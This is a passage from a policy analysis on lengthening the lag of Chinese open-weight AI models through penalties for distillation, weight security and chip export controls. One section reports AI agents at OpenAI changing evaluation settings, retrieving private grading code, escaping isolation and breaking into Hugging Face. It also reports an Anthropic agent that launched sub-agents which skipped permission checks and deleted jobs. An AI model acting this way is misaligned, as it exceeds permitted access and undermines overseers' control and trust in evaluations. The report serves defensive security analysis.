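On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies NSTM-4, a memorandum on distillation. It promises to tell AI companies who is distilling their models and how, to help the companies coordinate, to develop best practices with them, and to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign distillers accountable. It imposes no penalty. In a follow-up memo, also titled *AI Distillation Attacks*, IAPS criticises NSTM-4 for not naming the legal powers the government would use and for ignoring the distillers' access to American chips.

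The memorandum can therefore lengthen the lag only through better defences or the threat of later action. The day after it came out, the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and also sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The warning didn't stop Moonshot, which by Anthropic's account ran its larger campaign against Claude between May and July.

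### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

U.S. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later. The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must also get round access controls, use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid training on the model's outputs. Officials may infer the purpose from patterns such as many coordinated accounts, questions concentrated on one skill, or queries that coincide with the development of another model.

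Under the third condition, a federal sanction depends on whether someone broke a private contract. Maldonado objects that these contracts differ between providers, change often and forbid much that is harmless. Maldonado would instead require both intentional account fraud and systematic extraction. These invented cases show how the two tests differ.

| Case | H.R. 8283 | Fraud plus systematic extraction |
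|---|---|---|
| A Chinese laboratory collects millions of answers through accounts in false names | Covered | Covered |
| A French start-up pays under its own name and trains a small model on the answers, against the provider's terms | Covered | Not covered |
| A student in Shanghai uses a reseller's account to collect 5,000 answers and trains a model for a thesis | Covered | Doubtful, because the collection is so small |
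| A Chinese laboratory buys transcripts from a data vendor | Unclear, because the laboratory sent no queries itself | Unclear for the same reason |
| A programmer in Beijing uses a foreign reseller's account to write ordinary software | The programmer is not covered, but the reseller is if it knowingly sold the access | Not covered |
| A company trains on the answers of an open-weight model | Not covered | Not covered |

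The bill covers the French start-up because its definition of "entities of concern" includes any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, as well as anyone based in China or Russia. It would not penalize American companies for doing the same.

If the bill passed, agencies would have 180 days to determine which foreign companies had distilled American models and which had sold the distillers access. The government would publish the distillers' names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". Within 210 days of the bill becoming law, a committee of officials would vote on adding companies to the Entity List. The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to freeze the companies' American assets and forbid Americans to deal with them.

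As worded, the bill requires a vote only on attacks that take place after the first assessment is complete. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the vote would cover at most 30 days of activity. A laboratory that stopped in time would avoid that vote, though the committee could still list it under existing powers, and the president could still freeze its assets for what it did before. This gives laboratories a reason to stop, but a quick penalty for the campaigns of 2026 would depend on the president. Even if the bill had become law on 5 December 2026, the deadline for the vote would have been July 2027.

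Just Security expects the assessment to show how much each laboratory relies on distillation. That would help determine how much distillation shortens the lag, even if no sanctions followed.

In June, Huizenga proposed adding the whole bill to a larger one and putting the Commerce Department in charge of the assessment instead of the State Department (U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026)). Congress had not passed the bill by July, when Maldonado urged members to amend and approve it. It appears not to have become law by early December.

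### Placing laboratories on the Entity List

The government can put a laboratory on the Entity List without a new law. The End-User Review Committee, which includes officials from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury departments, can add a company if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe it acts against American security or foreign policy. Officials then normally refuse licences to supply it.

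Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025. It still distilled Claude, according to Anthropic, and it published GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model in hacking. Z.ai might have moved faster without the listing, but its record is poor evidence that a listing adds much delay. The most advanced chips already need a licence for any buyer in China, so a listing adds fewer obstacles for an AI laboratory than for most companies. A listing restricts what others supply to the company, but it does not stop the company from publishing weights or Americans from downloading them. The threat of being listed also can't deter Z.ai, because it is already on the list.

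Freezing a company's assets would be more severe. Overseas data centres might refuse to serve a sanctioned laboratory for fear of losing their American banks and suppliers. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases and expects to take a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Doubling the interval would raise the average lag behind the frontier by about three months, if each new Kimi model came as close to the frontier as before and no other laboratory published a better model in the meantime.

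An asset freeze might also make it illegal for American companies to license a sanctioned laboratory's weights. That would do little to delay misuse, because a criminal who has downloaded the weights can ignore the sanctions. The freeze also might not cover free downloads, because the emergency-powers law exempts "informational materials" such as publications and films, and weights may qualify.

By early December 2026 the United States had not announced a sanction on any Chinese laboratory for distillation, though it had come close to listing DeepSeek on wider security grounds. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The panel had decided the previous year,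 according to a Reuters account relayed in *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026).

In July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened to sanction laboratories found to have built their models on theft. On 18 November, Reuters reported that officials had still not punished Chinese AI companies (The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). They were considering the milder step of making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

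Two other actions that autumn were not penalties on distillation, though they could be mistaken for them. In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' computer systems (Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026)). The ban limits who uses the models but not how DeepSeek builds them. In late November the Commerce Department added seven companies in Southeast Asia, including a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, to the Entity List. Its stated reason was the risk that they would divert advanced chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

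### Letting competitors share threat data

When Anthropic bans a distiller, the same people can open accounts with OpenAI or Google. Those companies could block them sooner if Anthropic passed on the payment details, network addresses and methods it had seen. The three companies already share some of this through the Frontier Model Forum, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and uncertainty about what it allows has limited the exchange. Just Security argues that narrow sharing of security data would probably be lawful, but that cautious company lawyers will slow it down unless they get clear guidance.

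In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and Congress wrote that protection into law the next year. Just Security proposes the same two steps for distillation, and *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill covering AI security risks more generally. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that states could permit cooperation on safety without waiting for federal action. Federal courts do exempt some conduct from antitrust law when a state clearly authorises and actively supervises it. H.R. 8283 would create a channel for companies to report attacks to the government but doesn't address antitrust.

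This measure carries no penalty and needs no proof against a particular laboratory. It would add time by interrupting the supply of answers, so it could work whether or not the laboratory published its weights. However, a company wrongly flagged by one provider might lose access to every leading model at once. IAPS wants the government to study the legal barriers first, and warns that any exemption must preserve competition and protect customers' data.

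### The House committees' report

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Its 12 recommendations include a group on penalizing "illicit extraction" and another on sharing threat information (House Homeland Security Committee). But the best-known recommendations apply to models because they are Chinese, whether or not their developers distilled anything.

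The committees want the government to bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for the first two. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. A contractor that used a banned model would have to replace it or lose the work. These measures would barely slow a laboratory that publishes its weights, because many of its American users pay it nothing. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer.

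Another recommendation could affect the lag more. The chairmen urged scrutiny of American companies that sell labelled training data to Chinese laboratories, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The report cites an unconfirmed estimate that these sales are worth about $500 million a year (Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026)). Laboratories cut off from Claude's answers could use this data instead. Restricting both would therefore delay them more than restricting either alone, though they could still hire experts in other countries.

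The committees also want a national effort to build American open-weight models. If it succeeded, it would reduce dependence on China but could shorten the open-weight lag.

### The case for penalties and the objections

IAPS supports penalties because Chinese military and security bodies use DeepSeek's models, account bans alone don't change the incentive to distill, and resellers profit from replacing banned accounts. It accepts that experts disagree about how much distillation helps, but considers theft on this scale reason enough to act.

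Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, also favours sanctions, but only for industrial-scale fraud. Fedasiuk argues that a ban on distillation itself would protect two or three large companies at everyone else's expense and would be unenforceable, since any customer can turn saved answers into training data. Fedasiuk expects action against distillation attacks to slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

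A fraud test and a terms-of-service test should usually produce the same result for the campaigns Anthropic has disclosed, because the companies used false accounts. The results would differ for a company that buys access openly, as ByteDance does from Microsoft. If such a customer distilled the models, it would break its contract without deceiving anyone about its identity. A fraud test would exempt more of the ordinary uses of outputs, but it would also exempt distillation by such a customer.

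Another difficulty is that the accusations come largely from companies that compete with the accused. Maldonado wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence for every name on the attackers list. Outsiders could find the September advisory's mistake about GPT-5's release date, for example, only because the agencies had published that detail. Maldonado also asks for explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing.

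Sanctions could also hurt American companies that have done nothing wrong. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot model. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could drop most of the others almost immediately. If a laboratory were added to the Entity List, these companies could still use the weights they already have, but an asset freeze might prevent that. Just Security recommends licences and wind-down periods to limit disruption, and notes that cloud companies would still have to check which customers were linked to a listed laboratory.

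China could also retaliate. In June 2026 it barred exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American companies after Washington expanded a list of Chinese military-linked firms (Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026)). Two of the ten, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are in an industry where the United States is trying to reduce its dependence on China. A sanction on Moonshot or DeepSeek might provoke a similar response, although that dispute wasn't about distillation. The DeepSeek decision suggests that fear of retaliation already restrains Washington. A laboratory that sees approved penalties go unused for a year has less reason to take the next threat seriously.

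## Protecting model weights from theft and leaks

Penalties and access rules can slow a company that is building its own model, but someone who steals a closed model's weights already has a finished one. If the thief publishes the weights, that model's open-weight lag ends at once. A state agency might well keep them private, since publishing them would reveal the theft and give the model to the agency's rivals.

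Using stolen weights is cheap compared with training a model. RAND, a research organization, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief needs only chips to run the model and knowledge of its structure, which the weights may reveal. It put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

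RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked. The first was Meta's LLaMA, whose weights Meta offered to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted them for anyone to download. The second, a model from the French company Mistral, appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

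In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so nobody had to break into its computers. Neither leak eliminated the lag behind the best closed model. OpenAI launched GPT-4 within two weeks of the LLaMA leak, and the Mistral model was reportedly only approaching GPT-4's level ten months later. The leaks are better evidence of the danger of sharing weights than of how well closed developers protect their own.

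### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from password theft and bribery to a military takeover of the building. It then defined five security levels based on the kind of attacker each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
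| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates, basic access controls |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
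| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, protected processors, occasional integrity tests of employees |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, supervised access for everyone |

Most people who work with a model only need to send it inputs, adjust it or measure it, and a restricted interface can let them do that without letting them copy the weights. This reduces the damage that a dishonest employee, or an outsider with an employee's stolen login, can do. Confidential computing, one of the Level 4 measures, protects the weights inside the processor while the model is running. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, though it was not ready for production use in 2024.

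Experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical. They disagreed most about the top two levels. Some believed that Level 3 measures would stop any attacker, and others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

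The levels therefore summarise expert judgement, and no test has shown that a given set of measures stops a given attacker. RAND concluded that Level 5 was not achievable in 2024. It also warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, a developer with excellent network security can still lose its weights through a forgotten copy.

### Slowing the transfer

Frontier weights take up terabytes, which gives the defender an advantage that most kinds of secret don't offer. If a developer caps the rate at which data can leave its systems, the time needed to copy the file out is:

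time in seconds = 8 × file size in bytes / cap in bits per second

The table applies this to a hypothetical 2-terabyte model and to a compressed copy a quarter of that size. A thief could make such a copy by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, with some loss of quality. The thief would need enough control of the developer's computers to compress the weights before transferring them.

| Cap on outgoing data | Full file (2 TB) | Compressed copy (0.5 TB) |
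|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

The cap gives the developer time to notice the transfer and stop it. A very low cap could make the theft pointless. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's index in early December, and copying the full file at about 2 megabits per second would take the same time. By then the thief might be able to download a comparable model for free.

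RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such caps on network traffic are practical. A model's answers to customers use little bandwidth. A service that writes a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out 32 megabits per second, and a thief who hid the weights in 1% of that traffic would need about 19 months to extract them. But researchers moving training data or experimental models between data centres may have to send terabytes in an afternoon, and a cap low enough to stop a thief would stop that work too. A cap also does not stop someone from walking out with a storage drive, so the higher security levels restrict devices near the machines as well.

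### What the laboratories have promised

The speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security* pointed out that the laboratories do not publicly state which RAND level they meet. The speaker added that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which even Level 2 forbids.

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections it calls ASL-3, a level on its own scale, not RAND's. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten controls, including caps on outgoing data, approval by a second employee before anyone gets access to the weights, and a block on software the company has not approved.

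These protections are not designed to stop a state that specifically targets Anthropic, or to stop about ten other groups with similar resources. They are also not designed to stop "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. ASL-3 therefore falls short of RAND's Level 3, which is supposed to stop insiders. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic wrote in its August report that no frontier developer can currently stop the most capable state attackers. The public version withholds caveats about six of the ten controls, so outsiders can't judge how well they work.

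Anthropic has relaxed its promises about future security. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy committed it to reaching RAND's Level 4 by itself once its models were capable enough. In February 2026 Anthropic turned this into a recommendation for the whole industry and dropped its commitment to pause development if its protections were inadequate. It argued that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead. It kept the ASL-3 protections and promised to try to match any competitor's stronger protections if the cost was similar. Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep, and note that an escape clause had always made the old commitment conditional.

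Anthropic now publishes nonbinding security goals. Its *Previous goals* (2026) shows that in February the company planned to start one to three ambitious research projects. The candidates included continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles and a system in which even researchers would use models only through an API. In April it chose two other projects, a small prototype of a research environment under extreme security and a method for checking that an answer came from a particular set of weights. The second project helps more against tampering than against theft.

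Anthropic postponed the first stage of the prototype from 15 May to 30 September to work on general security improvements. In the October update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had broadly met the goal, though it had not concentrated on physical security. In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It aims to complete most of the general improvements by 1 July 2027. In the same roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, so the models that most need protection may exist before the improvements are complete.

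### Agents inside the network

On 19 July 2026, five of OpenAI's own AI agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers, according to an OpenAI account that thezvi quoted in November. The five agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The same month, agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 1,200 of the supposedly isolated agents in that evaluation had been communicating with one another.

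The agents reportedly took grading code, which doesn't show that they could have taken weights. Code is small enough to copy in moments, while a cap on outgoing data might have stopped a weight file of several terabytes. But the agents got from their test environment to research machines that should have been out of reach. This gives developers that rely on separation between systems to protect their weights reason to worry, because AI agents already work inside their networks and a thief might be able to use them.

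ai.rud.is describes a smaller incident at Anthropic. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because of the deletion, since its monitoring didn't cover those agents. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping the checks.

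In April 2026 Anthropic also learned that contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key to several of its models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. The contractors never reached the weights. thezvi worries most that they could have used the key for distillation, through which a developer can lose some of the value of its weights even if the weights stay secure.

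### What stronger security costs

RAND expects Level 4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the levels below it, and possibly to require changes to how companies set up their data centres. Researchers would wait for approvals, work through restricted interfaces and lose some of their usual software. Some Level 5 measures could take years to put in place. RAND's experts gave widely varying estimates of how burdensome these measures would be. Anthropic is now running real workloads in its prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity, but gave no figure in its October update.

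Slower research could also reduce the lag that security is supposed to protect. If strict security slowed every closed developer by a hypothetical 10% for a year, while open-weight developers kept their usual pace, the lag would shrink by about five weeks. The effect would be smaller if the open-weight developers depended on distilling closed models, because those models would improve more slowly too.

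### Making weight security a legal duty

A legal duty could address Anthropic's reason for relaxing its commitment, since its American competitors would have to bear the same costs. Williams and Freund argue that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei has since called for binding rules to replace laws that mostly require disclosure. Under his proposal, developers of advanced models would have to meet strong security standards for their weights, test their defences regularly, and work with the government against major attackers.

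In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposes applying such duties to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. These thresholds would cover the companies whose weights are most worth stealing and exempt small ones. However, the Mistral leak came from a customer, so the duties would have to include control over the copies developers give to others.

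In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that governments keep weights from terrorists and small pariah states, with controls similar to those on other sensitive information. This may not be much easier than keeping weights from a great power. RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on hacking, presumably each year.

Others want the government to help build the defences. IFP, a think tank, proposes a national effort to reach Level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first version of the detailed requirements for that level. RAND thinks reaching Level 5 will probably require help from national security agencies.

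A law that simply required a RAND security level might work badly. RAND offers its lists of measures as guidance, not as a compliance regime, because a fixed list can draw a company's attention away from its own weak points. Regular attacks by independent testers would be a better check, though a company could withstand them and still be vulnerable to a state with methods the testers lack.

### Whether it lengthens the lag

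Nobody has shown that any leading open-weight model derives from the stolen weights of a closed frontier model. If theft has played no part in the current lag of three to four months, better security can prevent a sudden loss but can't lengthen the lag. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year (again an invented figure) that someone steals the best closed model and publishes it at launch. Removing that risk would add only about five days to the average lag. The average understates the value of security, though, because if Claude Mythos 5 were published, every attacker would have its hacking ability before defenders had time to prepare.

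The absence of known cases is good evidence that nobody has published stolen frontier weights, because the developer could recognise its own file, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody has stolen any. According to RAND, most intrusions by sophisticated, persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. A laboratory with a stolen model could also run it privately and train a student model on its outputs, with its full reasoning visible and no accounts that the developer could ban. If the laboratory then published the student, the weights would be entirely different, and any resemblance to the stolen model would look like ordinary distillation.

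The distillation campaigns of 2026 are some evidence against this. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba would have had little reason to collect tens of millions of answers from Claude through fraudulent accounts if they already had its weights. But Anthropic expects stricter customer checks and distillation defences to make theft more attractive, according to ai.rud.is, so weight security may matter most for preserving any delay those measures achieve.

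Securing a model's weights does not protect the methods used to develop it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal the techniques behind a model, and a person can pass on some of these techniques in a brief conversation. A rival that learned a new training method this way would still need the chips and time to train a model, but it could publish the resulting weights without access to the originals.

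## Restricting chips and computing power

A laboratory that knows how to train a frontier model still needs many advanced chips to do it. The United States has limited China's supply of these chips since 2022, mainly to keep Chinese AI behind American AI. Because the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, these limits should also lengthen the open-weight lag.

### How a shortage becomes a delay

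A developer's effective computing power depends on how much hardware it has and how efficiently its training methods use that hardware. Suppose the leader trains a model today with an amount C, while a follower has only C/k. If the follower's effective computing power grows by a factor of g each year, it has (C/k) × g^t after t years. It can match today's model once this equals C, which happens after:

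t = ln k / ln g

If g is 6, the follower needs about 11 months when k is 5 and about 15 months when k is 10. The leader will have a better model by then, but the open-weight lag, like this estimate, measures the time to reach a fixed level of capability.

Each halving of the follower's computing power adds the same delay, ln 2 / ln g years, however much computing power it had before. That is 4.6 months if g is 6 and 3.6 months if g is 10. A single cut adds this delay only once, so the delay keeps growing only if the follower's computing power grows more slowly than the leader's every year.

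The world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI (2026). If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, as assumed earlier for illustration, g is about 10. A g of 6 would mean that better methods cut the compute needed by less than half each year.

Estimates of k range from about five to nine. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%, which makes k about five. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* is the source of the shares mentioned earlier, 72% and about 10%, which make k about seven. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives the highest estimate, an American advantage of nine to one.

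| Source of the estimate | k | Delay if g = 6 | Delay if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, cited by Just Security | 5.3 | 11 months | 9 months |
| Epoch AI | 7.2 | 13 months | 10 months |
| Parrack | 9 | 15 months | 11 months |

### Why the observed lag is shorter

The best open-weight models are only three to four months behind in general ability. If g is 10, a four-month lag implies a k of about 2.2, far below any of these estimates. Some other estimates of the gap are closer to what the formula predicts. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead, with roughly seven times China's computing capacity. Just Security gives an average lag of about seven months since 2023.

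Part of the mismatch arises because k compares countries, while the lag compares individual models. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power is probably outside the frontier laboratories, so a sevenfold national advantage needn't mean a sevenfold advantage for the best American model. But the gap between companies can also be wider than the national one. Anthropic's compute spending, for example, is more than ten times that of MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Anthropic and OpenAI have also been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole.

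National shares also count chips by location, so China's share excludes the many chips its companies rent abroad. The Russian news site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, estimated that these rentals would equal about one million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026. Before the United States restricted such rentals, it forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that around two million H100 equivalents were in China at the end of 2025, so renting may increase Chinese companies' computing power by about half.

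Chinese laboratories have also become more efficient. Moonshot AI wrote in *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 open day") that its computing power was not plentiful, but that new methods had made each unit about 2.5 times as productive. If American companies had made no similar gain, this alone would cut a k of 7 to about 3. The American companies probably made some gains too, but they publish little about their methods, so outsiders can't tell how much of Moonshot's improvement was an advantage over them.

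Distillation also saves compute, and the measured lag may understate the real one. These explanations together could easily account for the difference, so the short lag is not good evidence that chips don't matter. It does suggest that estimates based only on national chip totals will overstate the delay.

### American controls since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. A year later, it expanded the equipment controls to cover more types of equipment and 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

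In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered chips and the weights of certain closed models (BIS, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). The risk-intelligence company Kharon describes it as a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries. Nvidia opposed the rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce it, arguing that the rule would have stifled American innovation and offended dozens of countries by putting them in the second tier.

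Dropping the rule may have opened a gap in export controls. Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese AI companies may have bought advanced chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS (2026) stated in guidance of 31 May 2026 that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is located. A spokesperson said this had been the law since 2023.

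### Permitted sales

The United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China but allows some sales of older ones. BIS used to presume it would refuse applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200, but since 15 January 2026 it has considered them case by case. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions include enough supply for American customers, testing by an independent laboratory in the United States, and safeguards on who uses the chips remotely.

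These sales could undo much of the delay. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China computing power that it could not produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so three million would roughly double the computing power Chinese companies have at home and rent abroad. By the formula, this doubling would shorten the delay by about four months.

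Actual sales may be much smaller. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that Chinese buyers have been avoiding American chips even where licences exist. If so, China's preference for domestic chips is now adding to the shortage that the controls created.

### Smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's computing power. At that level, stopping smuggling from the start would have added two to three months to the delay.

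Trade records offer some support for an estimate of this size. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though mismatched trade figures can have innocent causes. According to Just Security, a senior US official alleged in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest.

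Enforcement has been slow. The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. The Commerce Department didn't put Megaspeed on the Entity List until late November 2026.

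Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that the department had acted late. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Concern about Beijing's reaction therefore seems to limit chip enforcement as well as sanctions for distillation.

### The rule on remote access

A Chinese company that can rent chips in another country doesn't need to smuggle them. Representative Michael Lawler told Congress in 2025 that the export rules covered shipments of chips but not their remote use. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts remote use by controlling the supply of chips.

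Anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement applies worldwide and, according to Morrison Foerster, covers later transfers too, including when an owner changes how it uses chips it already has.

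The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is how many trillion operations it can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800 and the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. That would be enough to run about a dozen copies of Kimi K3 on the hardware Moonshot recommends, but it is tiny compared with the clusters that train frontier models.

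A Chinese company might try to stay below the threshold by renting a little computing power from each of many data centres. But the rule counts linked data centres together if they share work and copy data as a single system. A training run should therefore be difficult to split up, because its chips have to exchange data constantly. Answering customers' questions is much easier to split between unconnected sites, so the rule will probably hinder training models more than using them.

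The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if their suppliers file reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes another exemption, for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. It also reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence rules.

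The rule has not yet had its full effect, because data centres that were already serving Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one risk losing future chip shipments. That threat should work well against operators that want to expand, but less well against those that already have all the chips they need.

The November rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights.

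The House has passed Lawler's bill, which would extend export controls to remote access. Bills in the Senate would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, have the Commerce Department track chips after export, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Tracking would address smuggling most directly, while matching limits would slow China's own chip production.

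### What the shortage has done to Chinese laboratories

Moonshot paused new subscriptions in July. It reserved all its available computing power for existing subscribers, according to Liu and Zhang (2026) in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions*. The pause is clear evidence that the company was short of chips for serving customers. It is weak evidence of how long training took, because Moonshot had already trained the model and American companies also run short when a product is unexpectedly popular.

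The November reports are more directly about training. Moonshot expects that losing all overseas computing would double the six months between its major releases. This is plausible because *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Losing rented chips would remove about a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies and, by the formula, add two to three months. The effect on the open-weight lag could be larger, since Moonshot currently sets that lag and depends on renting more than the average company does.

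This is a forecast that the press got from anonymous sources, and it assumes Moonshot would lose all access. The company might get a licence for some of its overseas computing, or find replacement chips in China.

Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but it is already late. A source told Reuters that the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, The Business Times reported. The same source blamed the delay so far partly on American companies' defences against distillation.

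On 23 November, Z.ai published GLM-5.4, which it made with less computing power by building on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, a chip shortage could delay Z.ai's largest models for longer than it delays the capabilities planned for them.

### Chinese chips

Chinese laboratories could avoid American controls if they had enough good chips from domestic suppliers. Huawei, the largest of these suppliers, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026).

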